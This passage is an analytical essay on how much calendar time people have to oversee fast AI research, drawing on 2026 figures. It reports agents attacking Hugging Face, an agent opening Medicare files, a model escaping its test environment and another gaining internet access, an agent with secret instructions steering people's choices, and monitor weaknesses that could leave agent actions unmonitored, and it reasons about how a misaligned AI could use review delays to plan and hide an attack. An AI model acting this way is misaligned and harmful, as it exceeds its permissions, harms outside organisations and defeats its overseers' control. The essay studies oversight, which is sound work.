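Some of the entries depend on each other. If the AI researcher is scheming, people cannot trust the better tests or simpler arguments it offers. If it is honest and has good judgement, it can work on most of the other problems. Research time therefore becomes more valuable once people have good evidence about the AI that will use it.

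People need calendar time to gather much of that evidence, and the AI loses years of research time while they do. If they find that the AI is scheming, the research it would have done in those years would have been worse than useless.

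## How quickly people and institutions have reacted so far

The calendar time people need also depends on how quickly they notice a problem and act on it, and some of these delays can be measured from events in 2026. The window had probably not opened that year, because nobody showed that AI could do research at 50 times human speed or design an advanced chip by itself. But people will not think any faster once it opens, so their delays in 2026 are useful evidence.

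### How much work AI companies have handed over

By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. In August it led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI agents did most of a task from a general instruction, while people supervised, corrected and approved the work. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents put in 5.7 workdays for every human workday. Pistillo and colleagues collected these figures, but each company measured its own, using its own method.

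The figures measure how much work AI does, which may differ from its effect on progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but much of the extra code may matter little. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has made the most extensive outside assessment. It found that AI was probably helping Anthropic to improve its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But the published version of the assessment leaves out most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic uses for safety never took place.

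People review very little of what the agents do. Each week, Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding sessions went to further review. These numbers come from the companies too, and Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform.

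Reading so few transcripts would be enough if the monitors reliably picked out the worst ones and the reviewers recognised the problems in them. Neither company has published a test of its human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting known faults in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. American airport security similarly tests staff who check luggage by projecting fake weapons onto their screens.

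If an incident produced 5,000 flags, people would need almost two years to review them at the current rate of 50 transcripts a week. They could surely work faster in a crisis, but the agents could keep acting in the meantime and cause more flags.

When AI prepares the options, the people who make the decisions have less control than it seems. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time.

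Companies also have a strong reason to hand more over to AI. Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, an AI that thought 50 times faster would finish such a session only 1.24 times as fast if people took as long as before. Removing the wait without speeding up the AI would make the session five times as fast. The real loss from waiting is smaller because one person can run many sessions at once, but such a company may still gain more by taking people out of the process than by buying faster chips.

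### How long people took to notice and stop agents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI traced the attack to them on 20 July, a week after it ended.

Another case took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an agent opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the event. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since the attack on Hugging Face and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of these organisations may have waited as long as Australia did.

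OpenAI reacted much faster in September, when a model in training gained limited internet access. An automatic monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

The table converts these delays into research time for an AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person. Nobody has shown that the agents in these incidents think that fast, so the last column is only an illustration.

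| Delay | Calendar time | Research time at 50 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| September incident: until a monitor flags the agent | 15 minutes | 12.5 hours |
| September incident: until a person starts to review the flag | 3 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| September incident: until OpenAI stops the run | 2.5 hours | about 5 days |
| Anthropic: until people have reviewed a selected transcript | usually under a week | up to almost a year |
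| Hugging Face: from the end of the attack until OpenAI traces it | 7 days | almost a year |
| Medicare: until OpenAI learns of the incident | 6 to 11 weeks | 6 to 10 years |
| Medicare: from then until OpenAI tells the government | 10 to 40 days | 1.4 to 5.5 years |

A misaligned AI could not use all of this time freely, because it would also have to wait for programs to run and for other computers to respond. These delays would slow an attack as they slow research. But they would have less effect on planning the attack or working out how to hide it, which is mostly thinking.

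Whether people react within hours or weeks probably depends on whether a monitor catches the behaviour as it happens. The September figures show how fast people can react when monitoring works. METR and Redwood Research reported in October that monitoring had not been certain to work, because an earlier review had found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

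Some repairs also depend on people outside the company. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing it was dangerous, but they did not release a new version until OpenAI reported the flaw.

### What happened during the training pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the first pause in August, after an unreleased model escaped its restricted test environment. OpenAI stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, moved resources to safety, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

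The September pause covered the training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI repaired the flaws, blocked internet access and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down, then resumed training on 1 October.

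This is an encouraging example of AI speeding up safety work that has a clear measure of success. But the pause ended once OpenAI had made its environments more secure. More secure environments can help contain a misaligned model, but they don't align it.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay did not follow an incident and was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic says it will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January.

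Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. It has also fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Smaller research projects have continued, so the company can make up for some of the lost time.

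Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. The newsletter article *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. It nevertheless argues that Anthropic did postpone something, because the prospectus for the company's stock market listing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. It adds that Anthropic alone decides when the model is safe enough to train, and that the company kept releasing new products that autumn.

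In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week delay in one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

Anthropic is also trying out a rule that could have a larger effect. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety research if it has found the model safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). An AI that thinks 50 times faster than a person could spend the equivalent of almost two years on alignment research alone during each 14-day period.

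Amodei has proposed a law that would make all leading companies wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates show how much the length matters:

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait after each new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

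These are medians of very wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait assume that companies start in January 2027 and apply the rule even to small improvements, which Lifland calls generous.

### Calls to slow down and the government's response

Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced companies in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

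Three months later, Amodei did call for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development considerably, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He thought that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment research. In his view, a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Staff at leading AI companies also called for a slower pace in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

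In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks before training a new model or using it internally. Independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees, and the government could block training that posed an unacceptable risk. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he argues that only a law can ensure that companies comply.

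OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day, 30 November. The company wants to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with limits that could rise as safety methods improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says it has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. The same suspicion makes restraint between countries unstable.

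The US government responded, but without a binding law. On 29 September, about ten weeks after OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face, the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his plan for independent evaluators. The government also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. AI working at 50 times human speed would do almost ten years of research in ten weeks.

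Passing legislation takes longer. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, three days after OpenAI traced the attack. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency powers over AI. In November it was still a bill, as was a September 2025 proposal for a government programme to evaluate advanced AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

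Governments can act quickly when they already have the power to do so. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order cited national security concerns but did not define them. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues warn that rapid progress could lead officials to adopt hasty or poorly informed measures, though it could also draw their attention to reforms they would otherwise neglect. Laws passed in advance would let officials act quickly on rules they had already had time to consider.

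### Whether pauses can make the window long enough

The pauses of 2026 show that AI companies can slow down without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI paused twice in two months and says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic insisted in June that others would have to stop too, but by November it had unilaterally delayed a training run. It had also held back its model Mythos from February to June, and Amodei says this probably lost the company much of a several-month lead.

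But the training pauses lasted between 11 days and about six weeks, while Amodei hopes for a year or two. In the earlier example of 30 years of alignment research done at 50 times human speed, at most about 1.4% of the work could wait for experiments or people if it had to be finished within a year. Six more weeks would raise that limit to 1.8%, one more year to 4.8%, and two more years to 8.2%. Even the gain from six weeks assumes that a six-week pause delays the dangerous successor by a full six weeks, and Lifland's estimate suggests that the delay would be shorter.

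Competition limits how much longer a voluntary pause could last. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped alone would therefore lose its lead within months. If all the American companies stopped together, they could pause for a year at most before Chinese developers caught up, unless the United States also slowed China down, for example by restricting its access to chips.

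Lifland thinks many years are needed, even with AI's help in safety research. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the negotiations fail, he would have American companies continue as slowly as they can without falling behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that good practice inside companies is enough and considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

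The evidence so far suggests that voluntary pauses last weeks, while the work may need years. It does not show how companies would react to greater danger. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and the economic damage was small. A more serious incident might lead to a much longer pause, if people could still contain the incident. Anthropic's decision in January will be a better test than the pauses that ended with security repairs. If the company keeps waiting because it is not satisfied with the model's alignment, it will have accepted an open-ended delay while its rivals continue.
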